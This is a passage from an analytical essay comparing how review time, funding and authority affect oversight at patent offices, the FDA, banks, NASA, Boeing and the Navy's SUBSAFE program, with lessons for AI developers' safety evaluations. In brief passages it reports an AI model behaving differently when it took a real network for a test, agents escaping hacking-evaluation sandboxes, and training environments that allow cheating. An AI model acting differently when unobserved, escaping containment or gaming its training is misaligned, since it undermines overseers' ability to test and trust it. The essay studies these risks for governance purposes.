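Examiners with less time grant more patents because the law presumes that an application is valid, and an examiner must grant it unless they can state a good reason to refuse. Finding one usually requires searching earlier patents and publications. After promotions, examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to prepare. One examiner told consultants in 2010 that there was "not enough time to do a proper job".

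The additional grants may have been correct, since a rushed examiner might also raise fewer bad objections. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's time, the inventions that examiner approved were less likely to receive patents in both Europe and Japan. This suggests that at least some of the extra patents were weak.

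The examiners' hours were cut over years, while they were also learning the job, so halving a new examiner's time overnight might do more damage. The study also counts patents and doesn't measure the harm they caused. But it shows that time pressure pushed patent examiners toward approval, rather than just making their decisions erratic.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work to deadlines rather than an hourly allowance. The agency aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* whether drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline turned out to be less safe.

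The corrected figures cover 314 drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Of the 88 that the FDA approved close to a deadline, 15% later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Of the other 226, 5% did.

The original study reported 14% and 3%. The FDA pointed out mistakes in it, and Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings. But he said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, and he released his data along with a 151-page memo. The FDA responded that it had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

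The difference between the groups depends on a few drugs. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with serious problems in the deadline group and 11 in the other. If five of the 13 had been in the other group, the rates would have been 10% and 7%, leaving little difference to report.

The drugs in the two groups may also have differed from the start. When a drug has a worrying side effect, reviewers ask more questions, so they are more likely to still be working on it when the deadline approaches. The same side effect makes a later warning more likely. The pattern could therefore have appeared even if the deadlines had never led anyone to skip a check. Carpenter and colleagues also examined the timing of approvals from 1950 to 2004, before and after Congress introduced the deadlines, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). That comparison can show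 whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but not whether the drugs in each group were equally risky to begin with.

The study gives reason to worry about deadlines but does not prove that they cause harm. Any harm would also have to be weighed against the benefits of faster reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a March 2008 report by KFF Health News, so patients got useful drugs more than a year sooner.

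### Fees that pay for more reviewers

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA user fees, which it spends on reviewing drugs, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. In 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News.

A company pays a fee when it submits an application, so more applications bring in more money for reviewers. Since a 2002 revision of the law, the FDA has also been able to raise the total it collects when its workload grows. An agency that relies only on taxes has to persuade legislators to pay for each increase, and its backlog grows while they decide.

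Fees keep up with the workload only if they cover the full cost of a review. Suppose an agency gets $340 million from fees and $340 million from taxes, and the number of applications doubles. If its fee income doubles but its tax money stays the same, its budget grows by only 50%, to $1,020 million. It also needs time to find and train the extra reviewers.

The usual objection is that an agency shouldn't depend on the companies it regulates. Critics of the drug fees called them a dangerous conflict of interest, according to Harvard Magazine. The seriousness of the conflict depends partly on what triggers the payment. In a proposal published by the Hamilton Project, a policy research group, Frakes and Wasserman recommended restructuring patent fees because the patent office has a financial incentive to grant patents when its fee income falls short. The FDA's application fee is better because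 it is due whatever the agency decides, but the FDA also collects annual fees on approved drugs.

An AI developer could charge its capability teams in a similar way. A team would give up a fixed amount of its budget and computing power to cover the review of each training environment or model it wants to use, whatever the result. If the team tripled its output, the money for checking would also triple, and the team would have a reason to submit fewer and better tasks. But it would also have a reason to describe major changes as minor to avoid the fee, so someone outside the team would have to decide what counts as major. No leading developer appears to have publicly described such a system.

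The developer wouldn't have to copy the FDA's deadlines. But teams that pay for reviews will probably demand a delivery date, much as the drug companies did.

### Risk officers with rank and pay

A reviewer may find a serious problem and still lose the argument about what to do. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied whether banks do better when the people responsible for risk have a strong position. It covered 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

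They built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method weighted the six facts by how they varied together, so the researchers didn't have to decide which mattered most.

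Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli define as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years, an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13.2% reduction in tail risk, which would lower the average from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

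That improvement is useful but modest. The crisis results are much larger, with profits 89% higher relative to the average for each standard deviation. But Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these results, because the crisis comparison doesn't account for unobserved differences between banks.

It is also unclear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with higher scores at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the largest banks' disproportionate holdings of them.

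A cautious bank may both lend carefully and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may not be the cause of its lower losses. The banks' behavior after the 1998 Russian financial crisis supports this suspicion. Those with high tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a new board that reduces lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli report further tests suggesting that such changes don't explain the whole result, but they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

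The study does show that a job title alone is weak evidence of influence. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did, including those that did worst in the crisis. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. Outsiders likewise learn very little from an AI developer's appointment of a head of safety unless they also know that person's rank and whom that person can overrule. Even the index doesn't measure the power to overrule. It infers influence from pay and seniority, and a bank that pays more may simply attract better people.

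### More attention from outside supervisors

Bank supervisors spend most of their time on large, complex or risky banks, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that receive different amounts of scrutiny. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each district give extra attention to its largest banks. A medium-sized bank that is among the largest in its district therefore gets more scrutiny than an otherwise similar bank of the same size that ranks well below its neighbors in another district.

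The five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five, according to an early summary in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog.

Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones and found that the more closely supervised banks had safer loans, less volatile results and less sensitivity to industry downturns, without lower growth or profits. In a 2016 draft, they also reported that these banks were more conservative in setting aside money for losses.

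This suggests that outside checks need not be expensive for the company that undergoes them. But the biggest bank in a region may also get more attention from local newspapers and politicians, which could make its managers careful even without the supervisors. It is also unclear from the hours whether the supervisors found problems or the managers behaved better because someone was watching.

When supervisors spend more hours on one bank, they usually have fewer for others. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used a mathematical model of supervisors' working hours to study the Federal Reserve's shift of staff toward the largest banks after 2008. They estimate that the shift raised average risk across all banks. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the shift may still have been wise, because the failure of a huge bank does far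 more damage. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when it assigns its best evaluators to its flagship model rather than to its smaller models and internal tools.

### Time, position and authority

The studies differ in what they varied and in why some reviewers got more of it than others.

| Study | What varied | Why it varied | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Instructions and checklists | Random assignment | Planted flaws found |
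| Facebook's Infer | When and where warnings appeared | The company changed its practice | Warnings that led to a fix |
| Frakes and Wasserman | Hours per application | Promotion | Patents granted |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Closeness to a deadline | The course of each review | Later warnings and withdrawals |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Risk officers' standing | Each bank's own choice | Share losses, bad loans, profits |
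| Hirtle and colleagues | Supervisors' attention | Size rank within a district | Loan risk, volatility, growth, profits |

The patent, drug and supervision studies all suggest that the time spent on review matters. Reviewers with less time approve more and may miss more problems, and companies that get more scrutiny take less risk. The drug study is weak by itself, but the other two are well designed and come from unrelated fields. Time pressure probably affects AI evaluators too, and some of them have had only days to test a model.

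Other changes are sometimes easier than giving reviewers more time, however. The security instruction in Braz's experiment needed no extra staff, and Facebook got far more fixes from the same warnings by delivering them at a better time. A developer with overloaded reviewers should try such measures first, because they take days to introduce, while hiring takes months.

Facebook's experience seems to favor putting the check as close to the work as possible, while the banking evidence favors giving risk staff senior positions above it. The difference is probably due to how much people give up by complying. A programmer can fix a bug quickly during code review, so a well-placed comment is enough. But a comment won't get a banker to give up a profitable investment, because that would mean losing part of a bonus. In an AI company, repairing a faulty training task is more like fixing the bug,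 and delaying a release is more like giving up the investment.

None of the six studies isolates the effect of authority, meaning the power to stop something. Patent examiners can refuse an application, but only if they have time to find a reason. Federal Reserve supervisors have legal powers over every bank in the comparison, so that study measures the effect of extra attention where authority already exists. An evaluator invited in by an AI company, without such powers, might achieve less in the same number of hours.

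### How an AI evaluation differs from a patent, a drug file or a loan book

When a reviewer runs out of time, the outcome depends on the default. A US patent examiner who has found no objection must grant the patent, while a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. AI developers mostly set their own defaults. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, makes pausing the default after a serious alert. The patent study suggests that overloaded evaluators will let more through where the default is to continue.

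An extra hour may also help an AI evaluator less than a patent examiner, who can use it to search more of the earlier patents. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its users may have no reliable test to run, however long the schedule. The two jobs are more alike when the evaluator is running a known test, because trying more prompts and tools is fairly similar to searching more documents.

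The text of a patent application also stays the same whoever reads it, but a model can act differently when it takes its surroundings for a test, as Claude did when it treated a real network as a simulation. Repeating the same artificial test for another week won't show how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real.

The biggest difference for researchers is that they have no reliable record to check AI evaluations against. Frakes and Wasserman could look up what the European and Japanese patent offices had decided. Studies of drug approval and lending can use later safety warnings and missed payments. If an AI evaluator misses a dangerous ability, nobody may find out until someone uses it. AI developers also release only a few major models a year, too few for statistical analysis. Even with 314 drugs, Carpenter's team ended up arguing about four or five of them.

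Training environments are much more numerous, and a developer could do as Braz and colleagues did and create its own answer key for them. Anthropic already has 80 real environments that it knows allow cheating. It could mix these with sound ones and assign them at random to reviewers who have two or four hours for each, with or without a note about what kind of cheating to look for. If several reviewers saw each environment, the company could learn within weeks how much an extra hour helps reviewers detect cheating, at least for the kinds it already knows about.

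## Investigations of control functions that failed or held

Statistics can show that reviewers with more time catch more problems, but they rarely record who could have stopped a project and didn't. Accident investigators and prosecutors can often find out, because they read internal emails and question staff. Their findings help show who paid the reviewers, who the reviewers reported to, what they could stop, and whether their resources grew with the work they had to review.

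### NASA's safety staff before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

The shuttle program decided how much safety oversight it needed and paid the safety offices at NASA's centers to provide it. The program was therefore paying its own reviewers, and could buy less oversight when money was short.

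Lines of authority were also muddled. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety. Before each launch, this person ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the program, and so had to give an independent opinion of their own work.

NASA's safety staff had formal authority to stop almost anything, but they couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. They had to accept the program's engineering or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", and the headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But a task force concluded in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission.

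In the 1990s, NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, cut its own safety staff and removed more than half of the mandatory inspection points. It had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

After Columbia's launch, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused because they had already decided that the foam was a maintenance problem. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without those pictures, using a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller than the foam. Their 40-minute briefing was condensed into a three-minute discussion for the senior managers running the mission. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts instead puts the burden of proof on those who think there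 is no danger.

Outsiders had been warning NASA about its safety organization for 17 years. The commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster asked for a safety office independent of the programs. NASA created an office at headquarters within months but gave its head no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programs for money. Government auditors pointed out these problems in 1990, and a 1999 review found that safety staff were still not independent enough.

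It is less certain that independent safety staff would have saved Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and an independent team might have grown used to the strikes too. But it could have tested how much foam the wing could withstand, as the board did after the accident.

### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but Congress has it delegate part of this work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. At Boeing, selected employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, and they can withhold approval from an item that doesn't meet the rules.

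Delegation handles a growing workload fairly well. A manufacturer with more designs to certify can assign more of its own engineers, while the FAA would have to ask Congress for money. The engineers also know the aircraft better than most outsiders could.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the full report, so it isn't neutral.

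The committee found several cases in which Boeing's certifying employees failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, before the aircraft entered service, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing. Some of those concerns never reached the FAA and didn't lead to adequate design changes. Telling the regulator would have meant bypassing the company's managers.

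More independence would not have fixed everything. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". A checker whose authority comes from written rules has little basis for refusing a design that meets them. An AI evaluator would have the same problem with a model that passed every required test but was dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover.

Congress later ordered an expert review of the system. The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Some of the certifying employees the panel interviewed doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. Such doubts do damage even if they are mistaken, because employees who expect retaliation are likely to keep quiet.

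Boeing had by then changed how it managed these employees, and the panel credited it with reducing the opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But interference was still occurring, according to a statement from Senator Cantwell's office. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

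### TD Bank's flat budget

US banks must watch for money laundering, and large ones use software that flags suspicious transactions for analysts to examine. In October 2024, the US operations of TD Bank, the country's tenth-largest bank, pleaded guilty to failing at this monitoring for almost ten years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* is unusually strong evidence because the bank agreed in its plea that its facts were true.

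TD's executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, although its US bank's profits rose by about 26%. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge of the controls listed staying within budget among their achievements.

The bank's software checked about 8% of transactions, which made up 26% of the total value. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most were presumably legitimate, but three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

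Some of the checks could hardly ever have found anything. In 2020, TD began applying two of its existing rules to Zelle, a payment app. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal customers' Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days. With these rules in place, TD told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, adds details about the queues, though TD neither admits nor denies the parts that go beyond its plea. In 2016, the head of investigations told senior managers that the unit was more than a dozen people short but recommended waiting before hiring. By 2018, the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of the program responded partly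 by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

As investigators caught up, they identified more customers whom the bank wanted to drop, and the queue of requests to close accounts grew. These requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed the thousands of requests a year to close retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, closing an account took nearly four months on average, and customers whom the bank had already decided to drop made another $5.16 billion in transactions. Similarly, an AI developer that automates the search for flawed training tasks could move its bottleneck to the people who repair them.

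Starting in August 2020, the overloaded team that handled reports from branch staff tried to reduce its workload by telling branches to stop reporting certain customers unless their unusual activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, several branch employees took this to mean that TD accepted the activity. The customers included a network that laundered about $470 million through the bank.

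TD had most of the parts of the three lines model. Its US compliance officer reported to a board and its audit committee, internal auditors found serious gaps, and the directors heard about them. But the officer needed the global head's approval for the annual budget and every hire, and had no direct authority over the manager of the monitoring software. In 2020, the auditors found three problems with how the bank reviewed its detection rules, and all three remained unresolved a year later.

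The officer also failed to use the authority that came with the job. Throughout 2020, internal reports singled out companies in that network for extraordinary cash activity. The officer was the only person receiving these reports but assumed other executives were too, and so didn't read them carefully.

TD turned out to have money for more compliance staff. After the government began investigating, the bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. The OCC, its main US regulator, then fined it $450 million and capped its assets, according to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The OCC also required the board to justify the resources it was giving to the repairs before the bank could pay a dividend. This condition is clever because shareholders had benefited from the savings on compliance, and their dividends now depend on the board explaining what it spends.

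In December 2026, TD was still repairing its controls and was increasingly focused on managing costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Cost pressure had originally weakened those controls.

### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review the next month. The bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and its risk management had not kept up. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

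That much-discussed vacancy was probably not the main cause of the collapse. When 2021 ended, the bank still had a risk officer, and it had already bought most of the long-term bonds that later led to its failure. The vacancy could help explain why the bank didn't reduce its exposure as interest rates rose in 2022.

Outside supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve had legal powers over the bank but used them slowly. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve was partly judging its own work, which is a reason for caution, though it openly criticized its supervisors.

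### How the Navy certifies submarines under SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, also began with a disaster. The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room.

Sullivan told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 such joints (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). During the submarine's last time in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only where this would not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

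The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive and set up SUBSAFE within two months. The program covers only what keeps water out and lets a flooding submarine surface. Other safety programs cover fire, weapons and the nuclear reactor.

It divides authority between three parties:

- The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and for meeting the safety requirements.
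- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The submarine safety office runs the program and audits everyone who does the work.

When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence for its safety to a senior official, with the other two parties present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official must discuss any dissenting opinions before approving the submarine, and a second review follows the trials.

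The evidence consists of records made during the work and signed by the worker, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. According to Sullivan, the Navy can't certify the submarine if a record is missing, even if the worker was skilled and the weld is sound. After certification, anyone who opens a safety-critical system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

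Auditors examine a sample of the records and installed equipment on each submarine. They also periodically check how shipyards, engineering offices and Navy headquarters do their work. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to hide a bad process behind good documents. In 2021, a former metallurgist at a foundry that supplied the Navy pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength tests on submarine steel for decades.

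The three parties are only partly separate. The safety office and the technical authority's representative both work in the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certifies submarines after major repairs, but the final authority on technical requirements is in a different part of the organization.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. According to Sullivan, the evidence suggests that the program would not have prevented that loss.

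The fall in submarine losses is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of it. Many of the earlier losses involved much more primitive submarines, and design, training and rescue equipment would have improved anyway.

The program also came close to deteriorating. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy created the independent safety office in September 1985, so that office can't explain the good record of the previous 22 years. Audits and required evidence had existed since 1963.

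### Whether NASA's technical authority worked

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA establish an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and waivers. According to Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, wanted a permanent structure because he expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. He thought a recent dispute over whether to send a crew to the space station had already shown that the existing system didn't resolve such problems by itself.

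NASA created independent engineering capacity, but a task group judged that the agency had met only 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. On that flight, in July 2005, the tank lost another large piece of foam, and NASA again stopped flying to redesign it. The independent authority had not ensured that the original hazard was gone before launch, but NASA responded better than in 2002, when it kept flying after a similar foam loss.

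The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the new authority worked. NASA had flown 87 successful missions in a row between Challenger and Columbia under the arrangements that the board condemned. Even if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. The program then ended, so there is no way to know whether the authority would have lasted for decades, as SUBSAFE has.

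### What separates SUBSAFE from the failures

| Case | Who paid the checkers | Whom they answered to | What they could stop | Resources as work changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA shuttle safety | Mostly the programs they checked | Center, program and headquarters | Launches, on paper | NASA cut them |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing managers and the FAA | Approval of a design item | Boeing could assign more staff |
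| TD Bank | The bank | Global head of the program and a US board | Customers' accounts, after long delays | Flat while profits rose |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The bank | Executives and the board | Unclear | Lagged behind growth |
| SUBSAFE | The Navy | Separate offices within the Navy | Certification of a submarine | Under strain by 2003 |

In every case the checkers worked for the organization they checked or for one of its contractors. The Navy orders, operates and certifies its own submarines, and SUBSAFE has no outside regulator. In-house checking can therefore work, at least under military discipline. It seems to matter more whether the manager with the deadline also controls the checkers' money, as happened with the shuttle but not in SUBSAFE.

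Senior titles and audits don't distinguish the control functions that failed from those that held. TD had a designated compliance officer and competent auditors, and NASA had a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's top official.

Two other differences are more convincing. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine with missing records stays in port by default, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger. SUBSAFE also keeps exceptions rare and does not let the program manager grant them. NASA had waived its requirements for about three-quarters of its most serious hazards.

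Refusal by default also means that a shortage of reviewers holds up the work itself. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine waits for its review, so understaffing delays the fleet and gives admirals a reason to hire more reviewers. At TD, by contrast, money kept moving while alerts waited. SUBSAFE's approach costs more, and the Navy stopped fitting inspections around the schedule only after it lost Thresher.

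Staffing is not clearly one of the differences. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures", but Sullivan told Congress that he was worried about his organization's ability to support and oversee submarine work properly in the near future. It had hired over 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and further cuts had been ordered.

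Another possible difference is how long leaders stay. The director of the Navy's separate reactor safety program serves for at least eight years, while OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders several times in its first three years.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Outside reviewers criticized NASA's safety organization in writing in 1990, 1999 and 2002, before the Columbia accident. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, denied that the warnings could be recognized only in hindsight, according to AIP's *Science Committee Begins Shuttle Accident Hearings* (2003), and the reviews support his view. TD's regulator and auditors similarly described the bank's monitoring problems years before it pleaded guilty.

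But these documents show only that someone had given a warning. Most large organizations probably have critical audits on file, and most don't suffer a disaster. And in 1996, NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that handing over shuttle operations had not created unacceptable risks. Someone reading all these reports in 2002 would have had good reason to worry, but couldn't have known that the next accident was months away.

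Another problem is that the cases were chosen for their outcomes. Investigators study banks that laundered money and aircraft that crashed, so banks with equally flat budgets and no scandal don't appear. The board likewise chose organizations to compare with NASA because they had good safety records. Other organizations may have copied their structure and failed.

In one of the board's comparisons, launches involving the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch, failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credits the verification with greatly reducing engineering errors. But the two groups flew different missions, and the commercial companies may have used newer designs, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to verification.

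These investigations are best at showing how a control function fails from day to day. They can't show how often a flat budget or an unclear reporting line leads to disaster, or how much risk a developer would remove by copying SUBSAFE. The statistical work on bank risk officers is better suited to these questions, though cause and effect are hard to separate there.

### Applying slow, well-understood rules to AI

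SUBSAFE also benefits from a technology that changes slowly. The Navy revised its safety criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, but the manual it issued in 1974 was still the basis of the program in 2003. Engineers know what pressure a hull must withstand and can test whether it does. AI developers release major models every few months, and their researchers still disagree about what many of the tests should be.

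SUBSAFE's narrow scope is easier to copy. A developer could require similar certification only for a few things it knows how to check, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet and whether the monitors are running. For each one, someone would have to produce a dated record of a successful test before a hacking evaluation could begin.

OpenAI would have benefited from a rule like the one for reopening a submarine's safety-critical systems when it restarted its hacking evaluations in July. Such a rule would have required someone other than the evaluation's managers to see proof, before the restart, that the agents could no longer escape.

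Developers cannot yet produce a comparable record certifying that a model is honest or will behave the same way outside a test. Requiring that proof would prevent any release, but a certificate based on the available tests might make people overconfident.

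## Limits on growth until controls catch up

SUBSAFE holds back individual submarines, while other organizations limit a whole activity, such as releasing software, lending money or building aircraft, until its controls improve. An organization can impose such a limit without finding more reviewers, and the limit gives people who want the activity to grow a reason to get the controls fixed.

### Error budgets

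Google's reliability engineers use an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have before releases stop. If the target is for the service to work 99.9% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime every 30 days. A faulty release that takes the service down for 20 minutes uses nearly half of that.

Most faults affect only some users, so teams often count failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. If 0.1% of requests are allowed to fail, a fault that breaks 1% of them uses up a 30-day budget in three days.

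In an example policy from Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks stops all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the service is back within its reliability target. If the team's own code or procedures caused the failures, it must work on reliability. If the cause was outside its control, such as a company-wide network fault, it can keep developing new features while releases are stopped. The chief technology officer settles any disagreements.

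The two sides agree on the number before anyone has a launch to defend, so they don't have to argue about each release. Developers also have a reason to test carefully, because a bad release may block a good one later.

One weakness is that old failures drop out of the calculation. A service that was down for an hour and then ran perfectly is back within its target four weeks later, even if nobody repaired the cause. Managers can also loosen the target. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the allowed downtime from 43 minutes a month to 216.

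An error budget makes sense only where some failure is tolerable, so it wouldn't suit model theft. But an AI developer could set a budget for smaller failures that tend to come before serious ones. For example, it might stop adding training environments whenever more than 2% of those in use turn out to be flawed. Anthropic's share of flawed environments was well above 2% when it froze its environments in April.

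### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for stronger board oversight and risk management, win the Federal Reserve's approval for them, carry them out and pass an independent review. The order originally required that review by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve didn't lift the cap until June 2025.

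An asset cap costs a bank more each year as its rivals grow, unlike a one-time fine. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose by 58% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. At that rate Wells Fargo would have reached about $3.1 trillion, but under its cap it stayed at $1.9 trillion. This comparison overstates the cap's effect, because Wells Fargo was recovering from a scandal and would probably have grown more slowly anyway, and JPMorgan bought a failed rival in 2023.

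Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, told shareholders that the bank had added about 10,000 people to its risk and control groups and was spending $2.5 billion more a year on this work than in 2018. Those figures show effort, but the independent review is better evidence of results. Regulators had also ended about a dozen other orders against the bank by the time the cap was lifted. But in September 2024, more than six years into the cap, another regulator found weaknesses in the bank's money-laundering controls. Nobody can say how much the bank would have improved without a cap, though a $185 million settlement in 2016 had clearly not been enough.

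In April 2020 the Federal Reserve made an exception and stopped counting certain emergency loans to small businesses toward the cap, on condition that Wells Fargo gave up its profits from them. The bank could ask for relief, but it needed the Federal Reserve's approval.

### Boeing's production limit

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had not put back the four bolts that held the panel in place. Later that month the FAA refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month, although Boeing had been planning for about 50.

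The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to improve quality, then tracked six measures, including workers' proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent on rework and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory. The original limit lasted nearly 21 months. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

For much of that time the limit probably made little difference to output. Boeing delivered only 265 aircraft of the 737 family in 2024, or about 22 a month, because it had slowed its factories to fix quality problems and then lost seven weeks to a strike. The company lost $11.8 billion that year, but it is not possible to tell how much of that the limit caused. The limit mattered more in 2025, when Boeing reached 38 a month and had to show good results on the six measures before it could go faster.

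The FAA's measures track the causes of accidents more closely than an accident count would. A factory can go years without a serious accident while its workers skip steps, but unfinished jobs and rework appear every week. The measures are still indirect, and Boeing supplied much of the data.

### OpenAI's training pauses

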